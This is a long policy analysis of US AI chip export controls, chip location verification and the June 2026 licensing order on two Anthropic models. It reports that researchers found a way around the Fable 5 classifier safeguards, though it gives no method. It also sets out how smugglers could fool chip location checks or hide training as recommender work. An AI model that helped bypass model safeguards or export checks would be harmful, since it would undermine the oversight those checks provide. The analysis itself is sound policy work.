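BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its treatment of Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. The difference makes sense because an operator can cut off a remote customer within minutes, while a company that owns the chips can keep using them or ship them to China. But case-by-case review gives BIS a lot of discretion, so an operator planning a billion-dollar building will find it hard to predict BIS's decision.

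### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so at most 757 of them stay below the threshold. For the newer B200, the limit is 333 chips.

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 757 H100s and trains a model on them continuously. Each chip can do at most 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Large training runs typically achieve around 40 percent of the maximum, so together the chips do

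757 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second.

At that rate they would need about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights, and a little over a year to perform 10^25. No developer would spend ten years training one model, since its competitors would have released dozens by then.

The threshold is therefore strict, at less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a university in India buy each year without a license. A set of chips at the threshold would draw less than a megawatt, while large data centers draw hundreds. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Almost all of them do exceed it in size, but their operators can still serve small Chinese customers.

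The limit looks looser for a developer as efficient as DeepSeek. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which 757 similar chips could supply in about five months. V3 was close to the best models when DeepSeek released it two years ago, though it no longer is.

Running a finished model takes still fewer chips. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, at one byte each, fit in the memory of 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece. A Chinese company could run up to 21 copies below the threshold and serve a fair number of customers. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold limits training much more.

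Since the limit applies to each data center or linked group, a Chinese company might also rent 757 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,570. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model on all of them, and connecting them closely could make them a linked group under the rule. But the company could run finished models at every site, or test ten training methods at once. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and it will lead operators to start designing their networks around the threshold.

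The threshold does not depend on how long the chips are rented. TPP measures speed, so a Chinese university that rents 1,000 H100s for six hours exceeds the threshold, while a company that rents 757 for a year does not, even though the company gets about 1,100 times as much computation. A limit on chip-hours would distinguish these customers much better, and operators already record chip-hours for billing. BIS could still make this change, because it is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

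### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers use to suggest products and social media companies use to choose posts. A Chinese retailer with shoppers in Indonesia, for example, can rent as many chips in Johor as it needs to recommend products to them. The exemption spares a very large amount of harmless business. It is also unusually fine-grained, because it distinguishes between two uses of the same chip by the same customer in the same building.

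The companies that most need recommender systems are also among China's leading AI developers. ByteDance runs TikTok and trains large language models, and Alibaba sells goods online and publishes the Qwen models. So although an operator can easily check a customer's name and line of business, it cannot tell from them whether the exemption applies.

An operator that rents out whole machines usually cannot see which programs run on them, but it can see how much power they draw, how much data passes between them and at what times of day. A system that answers shoppers' requests is busiest when people are shopping, and each request takes a fraction of a second. Training a language model keeps thousands of chips near full power day and night for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic as they exchange results. An attentive operator can tell these patterns apart.

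But recommender systems also need training, which looks much more like training a language model. Older recommenders kept most of their weights in huge lookup tables and did little arithmetic, which made them fairly distinctive. Newer ones often use the same kind of neural network as chatbots. In 2024 Meta described one with 1.5 trillion weights that treats a user's past actions much as a language model treats words. Neither its size nor its type of arithmetic would reliably distinguish it from a language model.

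Suppose a retailer rents 20,000 H100s for recommendations and secretly uses 2,048 of them to train a language model. If it matched DeepSeek's efficiency, it could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in 57 days. The operator would see some machines working harder than others, but the retailer could say it was updating its recommender.

The operator could ask how many shoppers the system serves and compare the answer with the number of chips. It could also write the permitted use into the contract and keep the exempt machines on a separate network. These checks would catch a customer who claimed to need 20,000 chips for a small shop, but probably not a large company that diverted a tenth of its capacity. Tools that measure the workload itself could do better, but they are still mostly experimental.

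The exemption also conflicts somewhat with BIS's own reasons for the rule, which include "weaponized disinformation", because recommender systems decide which posts hundreds of millions of people see. BIS could reply that a company does not need scarce American chips to promote a false story, and that BIS is mainly worried about weapons and cyberattacks. The exemption is still worth having, because without it BIS would have to license a large share of Asian online shopping. The exemption would be more convincing if operators had to report how much exempt capacity each customer used.

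### Licenses for five countries

Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license regardless of who the data center's customers are. Apart from these five countries, the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule returns destination-based licensing to the countries covered in 2023. BIS's concern about diversion through the four Southeast Asian countries is understandable, since the largest alleged smuggling cases, Megaspeed and Super Micro, both involved that region. The reason for including Brazil is less clear from the public record.

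Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, so Microsoft can receive chips for a data center in Johor without a license. A Malaysian competitor must apply for one, even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals. The repeal also removed several of the Diffusion Rule's license exceptions, apparently including the one for small orders, so a local university that wants eight chips would also have to apply.

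A US headquarters is a reasonable proxy for low risk, because American courts and investigators can reach the parent company and its records. But the proxy is far from perfect, since Super Micro, the server maker in the alleged smuggling case, is a Californian company. The rule also gives American companies a commercial advantage, which their Malaysian competitors will notice.

American companies still need a license under section 744.24 if they serve large Chinese customers. The table shows how the requirements combine for chips going to seven data centers, assuming that each has only the customers listed.

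| Owner and location of the data center | Customers | License needed for the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company, Japan | Chinese company renting 500 H100s | No |
| Japanese company, Japan | Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s to train a chatbot | Yes |
| Japanese company, Japan | Chinese retailer renting 5,000 H100s to recommend products | No |
| Malaysian company, Malaysia | Malaysian hospitals | Yes |
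| American company, Malaysia | Malaysian hospitals | No, if the exporter reports the required information |
| American company, Malaysia | Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s to train a chatbot | Yes |
| Chinese company, Japan | Anyone | Yes, under the older headquarters requirement |

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warned that it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, with measures ranging from import restrictions to a lower status in the export control system. The warning puts pressure on governments such as Singapore's, which does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. It could also backfire, because a government that fears losing its supply of chips has a reason not to report smuggling it discovers.

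### Reasons and legal objections

BIS presents section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls". Chinese companies already needed a license to own advanced chips abroad, and renting them gives much the same ability to train a model that could help design weapons or break into computer networks. The security argument is hard to dispute, since a developer can train the same model on 5,000 chips whether it owns or rents them.

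Morrison Foerster reports that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators who built those projects can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions. They can also ask why the House passed a bill to control remote access if existing law already did so.

BIS has a stronger legal case for new shipments, because it has long required licenses based on what a buyer will do with an item, as it has since 2022 for chips going into Chinese supercomputers. A data center operator's later decision to take on a Chinese customer also fits BIS's definition of an in-country transfer fairly well. The hardest cases are chips that a Chinese company was already renting on November 19, because neither their location nor their user has changed. That may be why, in the rule, BIS threatens to restrict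 future purchases by the operators of those chips. The threat is serious for a data center that has to replace its chips every few years, even if a court would not treat the existing rental as a violation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its authority under the 2018 act to issue the rule without giving companies prior notice or a chance to comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Its press release said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticized the Commerce Department for acting late on Megaspeed. BIS's licensing officers now have to interpret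 other officials' text, including what counts as a recommender system or a linked data center.

### The first weeks

The rule quickly affected data centers in Southeast Asia, because Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market, according to Garcia Herrero. Some operators began looking for American customers to replace them. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, Stan (2026) quotes the head of Liquid Compute, a company that tracks rental prices, as saying they were "trying to broker it into the US". The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to the company's index, cited in The Business Times. The rule is probably not the only cause, because some of the drop may have come before it and AI companies' share prices were also falling in November.

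Malaysia has the most to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $31 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). The Malaysian government advised operators not to host or serve the seven firms, including Megaspeed, that Washington had just put on the Entity List (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Singapore's first response was more cautious, with the government still assessing the details (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026).

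The clearest indication of how the rule could affect Chinese developers comes from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor would then arrive in July 2027 or later instead of around January 2027.

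That estimate is for a complete cutoff, which the rule does not impose. Moonshot can still rent chips below the threshold, and its suppliers can apply for licenses. The sources are anonymous, and a Chinese developer may gain from exaggerating the damage if it hopes for an exemption or help from Beijing. Still, a doubling is plausible for a company that does much of its training abroad, and it would be a larger effect than has been demonstrated for most earlier chip controls.

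Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November, but delayed it. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, and thought the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the smaller model match models three or four times as large. If that is right, Chinese developers are learning to do without some of the computing power the rule takes away.

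## Chips that can prove where they are or how they are used

Since November 2026, a Malaysian data center that serves only local hospitals has needed a license for advanced chips, because BIS cannot tell which Malaysian buyers will send chips on to China. Officials could treat these buyers differently if they could check each chip after delivery. Proposals range from checking a chip's location to designing chips that count their own operations and stop working when a license runs out.

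### What the Chip Security Act requires

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to make regulators track chips after sale and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors, is milder. Its original text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an early draft excluded consumer hardware, did not mandate kill switches, and postponed performance limits until after a feasibility study.

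The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under its main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a security mechanism on every covered chip exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The deadline applies to Commerce, which would decide what chipmakers, exporters and buyers then have to do.

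The March version is looser than the original because the mechanism no longer has to be part of the chip. Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists company attestations and location signals as other options. Commerce also has to choose techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, so it could comply by ordering audits, without requiring any changes to the chips.

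Shepardson and Freifeld report that the final defense bill of December 2026 requires businesses to track their chips. Negotiators softened other chip measures in the bill, so the details may differ from the March version.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports this. Prosecutors say the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors and had one of them pose as an assistant from the data center's law firm. Commerce could fix the problem by requiring audits at short notice in its rule.

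### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It also needs a secret key, unique to each chip, which advanced AI chips already contain. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and sends back the result.
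3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that chip could have produced.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signals could have covered in that time.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away if the signal traveled through optical fiber, or 1,500 kilometers if it traveled by radio at the speed of light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber. A smuggler could not get a faster reply by having a computer in Singapore answer for the chip, because that computer would not have the chip's key.

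The same reply could have come from Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, both within 1,000 kilometers. A second server in another city would narrow the area. But the check does not identify the user, because a chip in a Singapore data center gives the same reply whether a local bank or a Chinese weapons laboratory is renting it.

A slow reply reveals little about a chip's location, because cables take detours and the time the chip spends signing adds to the delay. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be in Shenzhen, or it could be near the server on a bad connection. The method is therefore much less useful near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond to confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam.

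*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways to cheat a location check. An owner can hide a chip's location by sending its replies on a roundabout route. A private fiber line can make a chip seem closer than it is if the server judges distance by typical internet delays instead of the physical limit on signal speed. An attacker who takes over a trusted server can falsify the times. The method also works only when a chip is installed and online, so it cannot detect a theft from a warehouse. But if 1,000 chips leave the factory and only 900 ever report, officials know which buyer to visit.

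A rudimentary form of location verification already works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Installation is optional, and smugglers would have no reason to install it.

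### Checking location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that the government could introduce within about a year. They rated how well each would work using their own judgment, not tests. The table lists the main checks.

| What it checks | Method | Readiness | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Visit the site | In use | High, mostly staff time | Dummy servers and copied serial numbers |
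| Location | Inspect by live video | Similar checks exist | Lower than a visit | AI-generated video |
| Location | Demand that the buyer send in random chips | Untried | A chip registry and secure storage abroad | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Location | Measure signal delay | Prototype | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Only covers chips that are online |
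| User | Investigate owners before a sale | In use | Staff time and data subscriptions | Hidden owners, and no view of later changes |
| User | Audit the seller's investigations | Similar checks exist | Auditors and a reporting system | Sellers may leave customers out |
| Use | Compare the declared use with the customer's business | Similar checks exist | Research in local records | Front companies with a plausible business |
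| Use | Audit how much computing power a cloud provider supplies | Untried | Access to usage and billing records | Customers can split work among providers |

Measuring delays is cheap. The highest estimate of the cost of running the servers for a year is about the price of 370 chips, at the average value of the chips Megaspeed imported.

Under the random returns proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry, and each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a buyer has secretly sent 1,000 of its 5,000 chips to China and BIS asks for ten at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. With 20 requests it is 99 percent. But if only 50 chips are missing, the chance that 20 requests include one of them is 18 percent.

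Data centers already replace broken chips, so removing a few more would not disrupt them much. An American supercomputing center with 1,056 A100s and H100s replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the buyer with 5,000 chips would replace 22 or 23 a year. An organized smuggler could sometimes bring a chip back before the deadline, since a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Singapore in about four hours, but doing so for every request would be expensive and risky.

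BIS would not have enough staff to run all of this even if Congress granted the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore let exporters or private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the work. No such accreditation system exists yet, although the H200 rule of January 2026 relies on independent laboratories to test chips before shipment.

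A system that checks registered items can miss unregistered ones. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons program. A location check can confirm that 86,000 registered chips are in Malaysia without revealing an unregistered data center in China. Chip inspectors therefore also need other evidence, such as shipping records and power use.

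### What a provider can tell about the work

A cloud provider can learn something about its customers' work from power use and network traffic, without reading their data. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that providers also record the type of chip, the hours used and how the chips are connected. Researchers trained a program on this kind of information, and it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model.

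That result came from customers who were not trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested such programs on customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several providers. Even 95 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 large customers were secretly training AI models, a program that was right about 95 percent of each group would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 innocent customers.

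The November 2026 export exemption for recommender systems requires operators to tell one kind of AI training from another, which is harder than telling whether a customer is training AI at all. A language model for customer service and one for military planning may produce the same pattern of power use and network traffic, so these signals cannot separate them.

Measuring the amount of computation is easier. Avellar and Grunewald would have the cloud provider calculate it for each customer and send the figures, with supporting records, to BIS or accredited auditors. The formula is

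total operations = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips.

A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40 percent of their peak speed performs about 10^24 operations, nearly a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. With such figures, BIS could replace the November rule's limit on speed with one on total computation. Providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud, to catch customers who split their work among several providers.

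These audits may soon matter more. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defense bill would make Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips. But a quantity limit protects poorly against the worst uses, because some weapons research may need fairly little computing power. A laboratory could do that work on computers in its own country or on a few smuggled chips.

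### Chips with limits built in

A location check detects a violation, and then somebody has to act on it. Other designs would make the chip itself less useful after a violation.

One design would give each chip an allowance of computation that the owner must renew with a signed license. With an allowance of 10^21 operations, an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would run out in about 29 days. A smuggled chip would then stop working unless the smuggler could get a new license. Ansari describes a version with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks the license independently. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to disable many blocks, but all of them would be exposed on the chip's surface.

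A second design would limit which chips can work together. The factory could put chips in fixed groups of 64, for example, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Sixty-four H100s have enough memory to run Kimi K3 at one byte per weight, but would need about four years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run. The 2022 rule achieved a less precise version of this with the A800 and H800, whose links to every other chip were slow. Both approaches share a weakness, which is that good engineers can find ways to train over slow links.

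The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It adds a second processor that monitors every instruction and all data entering or leaving the AI chip, inside an enclosure meant to resist tampering. Engineers could program this processor with different rules, so it could in principle enforce a limit on training without restricting other work. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who breaks it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published how much the constant monitoring would slow the chip.

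| Feature | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unique signing key | In products |
| Counters for operations, link traffic and power use | In the H100, but designed for debugging and easy to tamper with |
| Location check by signal delay | Prototype on the H100, with Nvidia's own version in development |
| Allowance that runs out unless renewed | Proposal |
| Fixed groups of linked chips | Proposal |
| FlexHEG | Proposal |

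Ansari cites an estimate that built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop fully, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Work that started in December 2026 would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and late 2034, too late to help officials with the chips now on order. Ansari also thinks demanding unbreakable hardware is unrealistic, and would settle for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it.

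### Objections to built-in controls

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster disputes this. He told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview summarized by Newsroom America, that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's questions.

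The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the bill, says Nvidia has also called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The Center objects to the trade groups' demand for testing on a global scale before the law takes effect, since nobody can run such a test without first deploying the technology. That objection is fair, but a prototype on a cooperative owner's H100 is weak evidence that the checks would work on thousands of chips in a smuggler's hands. Commerce could apply the requirement first to exports to the five countries for which licenses are already needed, then expand it if it works.

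Nvidia's public objection is about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and hidden access built into chips would give hackers a way in, though he accepted optional software that the owner controls. The objection applies fully to expiring licenses, because anyone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down a hospital's computers. A location check is much less dangerous because the chip only has to sign a number, and the check doesn't need the power to turn the chip off, although its software could still contain flaws. CSIS notes that the draft bill prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

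The privacy risk also depends on the design. Most cloud companies publish roughly where their data centers are, so a check that locates a chip to within a few hundred kilometers reveals little. Military and intelligence sites are different, and many keep their computers off the internet. According to the Center for AI Safety, the bill would let them use on-site audits instead. Counting a chip's operations is more intrusive, because a competitor could learn from the figures when a company had started training a new model.

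Another worry is that foreign buyers will choose Chinese chips to avoid American tracking. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20. When the Senate prepared to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defense bill in July 2026, the Chinese embassy told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", as Chow reports, though its statement did not mention tracking.

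For now, few buyers outside China could switch to Huawei's chips, because Huawei can already sell nearly every advanced chip it makes. That could change in the years it would take to develop expiring licenses. A foreign government might reasonably accept a location check but refuse to run its hospitals on chips that Washington could turn off.

New requirements can do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already brought into China. Nvidia could add location checks to many existing chips with a software update, but their owners would have to install it. The March version of the act covers an old chip only if someone exports it again or transfers it within a foreign country. But the smuggled chips will lose value as they age. A B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so each new generation that ships with a working location check would reduce the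 share of computing power that officials cannot trace.

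## The June 2026 order to license two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls it the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Officials can inspect a chip because it has a physical location, but users of a closed-weight model have nothing to inspect, since they only send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back. The department narrowed the requirement once and dropped it after 18 days.

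### From release to withdrawal and back

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic explained at the launch that separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they detected either, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 didn't have the safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that protect important software and infrastructure.

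At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Just Security called the letter's breadth unprecedented. By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, while its other models kept running.

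The company's technical staff then met officials almost every day. In a June 26 letter, first reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick allowed organizations on an attached list to receive Mythos 5 without a license. Fable 5 remained offline. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide.

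### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no evidence for this. But Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so it would be useful to an intelligence service. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

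David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the order as a reluctant last resort. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarizes, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models had the same abilities. The company thought that no developer could make perfect safeguards and that applying this standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

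Later tests support Anthropic's view of the reported weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could reproduce the results, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, Chinese intelligence could get the same results from a Chinese model without using this weakness.

A determined intelligence service might still have found a worse weakness. Anthropic had disclosed at the launch that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a general bypass in a brief test. The leading American models also had abilities that Chinese ones lacked. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test in July 2026 in which British and American government researchers tried Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, on 41 recent flaws in browser software. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable closed-weight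 models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 out of 41. Officials therefore had good reason to worry about what the underlying model could do, but little evidence that Fable 5, as Anthropic sold it, would use those abilities for a foreign spy.

Some critics suspected a political motive for the June order. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, objected that the government had left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone even though it had the same weakness. But Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. On June 26 OpenAI released its next model only to a small group of partners,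 at the government's request.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not cover an American using Fable 5 in Ohio. Under the EAR, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a license to serve a Canadian in Ohio on a work visa. Because the order also covered every foreign destination, Anthropic apparently also needed one to serve a US citizen visiting Toronto.

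Anthropic did not know the nationality or true location of most of its users. According to the R Street Institute, people register with an email address, the form does not ask for their nationality, and they can fake their location with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country. Even a perfect block on foreign locations would not have stopped foreigners inside the United States from using the models, which counted as a deemed export. Anthropic says it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

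Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so guessing which users were foreign was dangerous. If Anthropic had had 100 million foreign users and a filter that blocked 99.9 percent of them, it would still have served 100,000 without a license. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers.

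Serving only American companies would not have solved the problem, because many of them employ foreigners. Anthropic does too, and Rozenshtein points out that a control that applied to its foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem.

The R Street Institute calls compliance "completely impossible". That was true on the evening of June 12, but Anthropic could have built a system to check its users' identity and nationality within months. Banks already check identity documents when they open accounts online, and defense contractors sort their staff by nationality. Such a system would have reduced users' privacy and Anthropic's sales. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that shutting off access may also have served a political purpose. A worldwide outage put more pressure on the government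 than a partial one would have.

### What Anthropic had to know under each version

| From | License requirement | What Anthropic had to know about a user | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Both models, for all foreign persons and destinations | Nationality or residence status, and location | None |
| June 26 | The same, except Mythos 5 for listed organizations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own | For Mythos 5, whether the account belonged to a listed organization | Listed organizations, Mythos 5 only |
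| June 30 | None | Nothing about nationality | Everyone for Fable 5 (from July 1), selected partners for Mythos 5 |

The June 26 list made access depend on a user's organization, which Anthropic knew from its contracts, rather than on nationality, which it could not check. Each organization decides which of its employees can log in. Because the exemption extended to foreign employees, nobody had to separate engineers by nationality.

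This meant that the version without safeguards against hacking came back five days before the version with them. That is reasonable if the danger depends mainly on the user, because an electricity company's security team can put a hacking tool to good use. Read literally, the letter also let an Indian engineer at Anthropic work on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5, which is harder to defend because they are the same model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

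When the license requirement ended, Anthropic went back to judging requests instead of users. It had meanwhile trained a new classifier with the government's help, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. A person's request is much better evidence of danger than their nationality, but a filter on requests still misses some attacks and blocks some harmless work. Anthropic chose to miss fewer attacks, so the new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

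In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or appeal.

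### Users in allied countries

The June 12 order made no exception for allies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies in 18 allied countries receive even the weights of the most advanced models under a license exception. Under the June 12 order, a company in London or Tokyo could not even query Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no remedy under their contracts. The June 26 letter did little for them. Anthropic described the approved organizations as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure, so a Belgian electricity company with the same need still had to wait.

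The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to leading models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had "never really felt" it.

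CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that they are drawn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, because no country can suddenly ban their use. An 18-day outage probably led few customers to switch by itself, since switching takes work and the American models were still better, but the longer-term effect could be larger. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to American control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski also doubt that Chinese models are a safe alternative, because Beijing could restrict future ones, though it could not recall weights that people have already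 downloaded.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. BIS had tried to define this category in its 2018 notice. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license for particular exports if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

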